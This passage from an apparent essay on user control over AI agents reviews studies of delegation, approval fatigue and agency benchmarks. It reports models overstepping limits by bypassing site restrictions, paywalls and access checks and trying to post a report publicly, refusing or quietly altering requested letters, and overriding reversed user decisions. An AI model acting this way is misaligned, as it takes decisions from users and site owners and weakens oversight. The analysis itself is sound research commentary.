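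The survey had no rating for authority, but the topic came up in people's written descriptions of how they wanted the AI to work. One person wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming" it. Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement "bounded autonomy" and present it as a recurring preference. By their count, people asked the AI to carry out the task in 48 per cent of the 2,156 usable answers, but explicitly kept approval, review or the last word for themselves in only 8.8 per cent. Many people may have taken their final say for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, but the answers cannot show that most people want to sign off on what an agent does.

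Trust was the strongest predictor of willingness to hand a task over. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with almost half a point more on the main question. People also wanted the AI to do more if they had already used AI for the same task, expected to save money or were willing to let the AI lead. Willingness to let the AI lead explains little, since it is close to willingness to let the AI do the task. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference once the other factors were taken into account. People who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted to hand over less, which somewhat supports the view that doing things is valuable in itself.

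These are decisions and tasks that people expect to hand over in situations they only read about. More than half of these people used a chatbot at least once a day, so other Americans may be more reluctant to delegate.

### Changing course with an assistant that remembers

A user who hands over the work still expects the agent to follow new instructions. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026; not involved in the household-robot study) examined what happens when users change direction after working with an assistant for some time. Yang is concerned that the assistant may build up a picture of the user and let it override the user's current request.

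To test this, Yang had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about removing a senior employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter, usually one offering Alex the job back. Five of the models wrote the letter all 130 times when they received such requests without an earlier conversation. After the conversations, the six models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Of the 197 letters, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested, mostly apologies or softer wording.

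In another scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 runs. They wrote no email in 45 runs, and wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead in the other 36. A user who gets a refusal at least knows there is a disagreement.

Yang then ran an experiment with 360 participants to test how people respond. Each imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When the lead investor pulled money out, all the participants chose to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. Some participants received the letter they had asked for. For others, the assistant questioned the decision, resisted it, or first asked whether they wanted to hear its opinion. Another 60 received a letter that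 only suspended the investment, and were not told of the change.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned, resisted or offered an opinion first | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Wrote a suspension letter instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |

The participants in the bottom row could read the whole letter, ask for changes or hold it back, and three quarters of them sent it. They also rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the assistant that had simply obeyed. Yang argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's text is not enough to give a person control over the action the text carries out. Judged by the instruction they had given, these participants lost the decision even though they could still have held the letter back.

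Some of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter may have changed their minds. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted suspension, and 11 still wanted to cancel. But these later statements are a poor guide to what people had intended. Of the 60 people whose assistant obeyed, 26 also said afterwards that they preferred suspension. Only seven of the 60 had sent nothing, so at least 19 had just sent a cancellation when they said this. The fall in cancellations from 88 to 12 per cent is stronger evidence than these statements, but it comes from an experiment with an imaginary investment, in which participants could not edit the letter directly or lose any money.

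The participants who met open resistance kept control of what they sent, because every letter sent was a cancellation. They could get one immediately by repeating the instruction, yet nearly half sent nothing. Those who reconsidered and decided to wait were using their authority, but others may have given up, like home-care clients who stop explaining how they want to be washed. Even the assistant that politely asked whether to share its opinion had a drawback, since only 61 per cent of the people it asked went on to send a letter.

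### When approval stops being a decision

Developers often try to protect users' control by making agents ask before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has asked users to approve commands before running them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone is weak evidence of whether users keep the decision, because a careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless. An approval is a decision only if the user would have rejected a bad request. Inserting a bad request would test this, much as researchers tested facilitated communication by showing the speaker and the helper different pictures.

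Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

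The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer who could lose a year's work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was defending its decision to replace most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. But neither point explains why testers refused less often as a session went on.

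Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent means to do before it starts, whereas requests to run commands may arrive dozens of times in the middle of other work. Users who reject a plan may only want it changed, but they have evidently read it. Feng and colleagues' approver may therefore make a real decision or simply agree without review, depending on what the agent asks and how often. On these figures, Claude Code's users still decide on the plan but not on many of the individual steps, even though they click "approve" each time.

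Many users have openly handed over those smaller decisions. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. This is delegation in the ordinary sense, because these users could have kept making the decisions themselves.

The answer is less clear for people whom Anthropic moved to the automatic check. It has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026. Users get a notice and can switch back with a keystroke. But someone who dismisses the notice without thinking, as they did when approving commands, has hardly authorised anybody to decide for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

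### Whether models ask, and what they leave to the user

An agent that asks too often wears users out, but one that never asks has to guess what they want. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models supported people's capacity to shape their own futures. For each of six behaviours, an AI wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another AI marked the models' replies.

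| Desired behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking a question when a request lacks crucial information | 12.8% |
| Helping students to work out an answer themselves | 30.5% |
| Correcting a false statement in the user's message | 30.7% |
| Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 37.2% |
| Leaving important life decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Accepting the user's unusual values | 41.6% |

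The models scored lowest on asking questions, the behaviour that matters most when an instruction leaves choices open. Twelve of the 20 models scored under 10 per cent. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 66.9 per cent, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit. A model that guesses makes a small decision the user has not made, and an agent may act on the guess before the user can correct it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a quick guess to a question, and such users knowingly leave the choice to the model.

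The score for important decisions is harder to interpret. In these tests, the user asks the model to make a major choice, such as whether to quit a job, gives reasons for wanting it to decide, and promises to act on the answer. A model loses marks if it decides. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7 per cent and OpenAI's 21.2 per cent, and a typical reply expressed some hesitation before recommending a course of action. Sturgeon and colleagues regard this as a loss of agency because the model knows little about the user's life and the stakes are high. Those are good reasons for the model to be careful, but the user has chosen to hand over the decision, like the nursing-home resident who said "let my son decide", and refusing also overrides something the user wants.

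The test of unusual values comes closer to the independent-living position. An imaginary user cares a great deal about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and has to choose between that and a conventional benefit like money. A model scores well if it helps according to the user's own values. Anthropic's models did worst, at 23.3 per cent, and were the most likely to steer people away from a strange decision, even though they were also the most likely to leave a big decision to the user.

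People disagree about which replies support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to score some of the replies that the AI marker scored. Agreement between each person and the rest averaged 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI marker agreed more closely with people's average score, at 0.58. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the scores cover single chat replies rather than actions.

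### Delegating a decision about resuscitation

Some people will lose the ability to make decisions and have nobody they trust to decide for them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) invited 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI agent as a possible proxy for decisions about resuscitation. Six of them could not name a person they would trust with that role.

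Participants told the agent what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to a terminal illness with weeks to live and relatives who disagreed. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. They could then correct the agent before the next scenario.

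Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent), but in nine of those the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its reasoning. The agent's recommendation matched the person's first choice in 56 cases (75 per cent). A fixed rule of giving CPR in the first two scenarios and withholding it in the last three, regardless of the person, would have matched that choice in 53 cases.

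The choices that Sim and colleagues list also suggest that the agent may largely have repeated people's earlier answers, which the researchers had fed into each new round. From the second scenario onwards, it recommended what the person had chosen in the previous scenario 57 times out of 60. Participants switched between wanting and refusing CPR 17 times, and the agent's recommendation matched the new choice only twice. This is the weakness that Yang studied, of predicting that people will still want what they wanted before. In real use, the person might be unconscious and unable to object to an outdated recommendation.

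Human proxies also misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited by Sim and colleagues. The agent's accuracy of 75 per cent is slightly higher, but it had only just received the participants' preferences, whereas a patient's daughter may have to remember a conversation from ten years ago.

People who appointed such an agent would be giving the decision away in advance, as they would to a human proxy. The participants differed over how much to give. Some suggestions would limit the agent to helping people work out what they want, while others would have it defend their wishes if relatives quarrelled. Another possibility was an agent that speaks for the patient but needs a human to sign off. The human would need to know the patient well to add much, since a stranger could easily approve the agent's recommendations as readily as the testers approved commands.

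In the nine cases where people accepted the opposite recommendation, they may have been persuaded by a good argument and so still made the decision themselves, or they may have gone along with a fluent explanation and given up the decision without quite meaning to. The study cannot show which happened. This matters because the agent's reasons would later be used in place of the patient's own.

### Assistants that work around a limit

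The division between deciding and carrying out also depends on the assistant stopping and reporting back when it cannot do the task within its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did not stop, in tests and in the company's own work. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and obtained data that was behind a fee or an access check. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

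According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, Anthropic classes most of the cases of unintended behavior in its Claude evaluations as "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task as given, it went around the restriction. The detailed examples involved ordinary tasks, such as searching the web and filling in forms.

If the agent in Dublin got around the man's price limit, it would decide for him that he should pay more, though he might have preferred to stay farther away or sleep on his sister's sofa. When an agent gets around a website's restriction, it also overrides a decision by the site's owner, who gave it no instructions. In both cases, the person who set the limit loses a decision, whether or not that person is the agent's user.

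Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Its report consists of examples, so it cannot show how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour. The company still took the problem seriously enough to cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating more clearly which targets, actions and parts of the network were allowed. Writers who stress discretion would expect this, since the instructions had left open how far Claude could go. But the company accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic checks.

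Those checks sometimes protect a decision that the user never stated. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Whoever chose the internal drive had presumably also decided that the public should not read the report.
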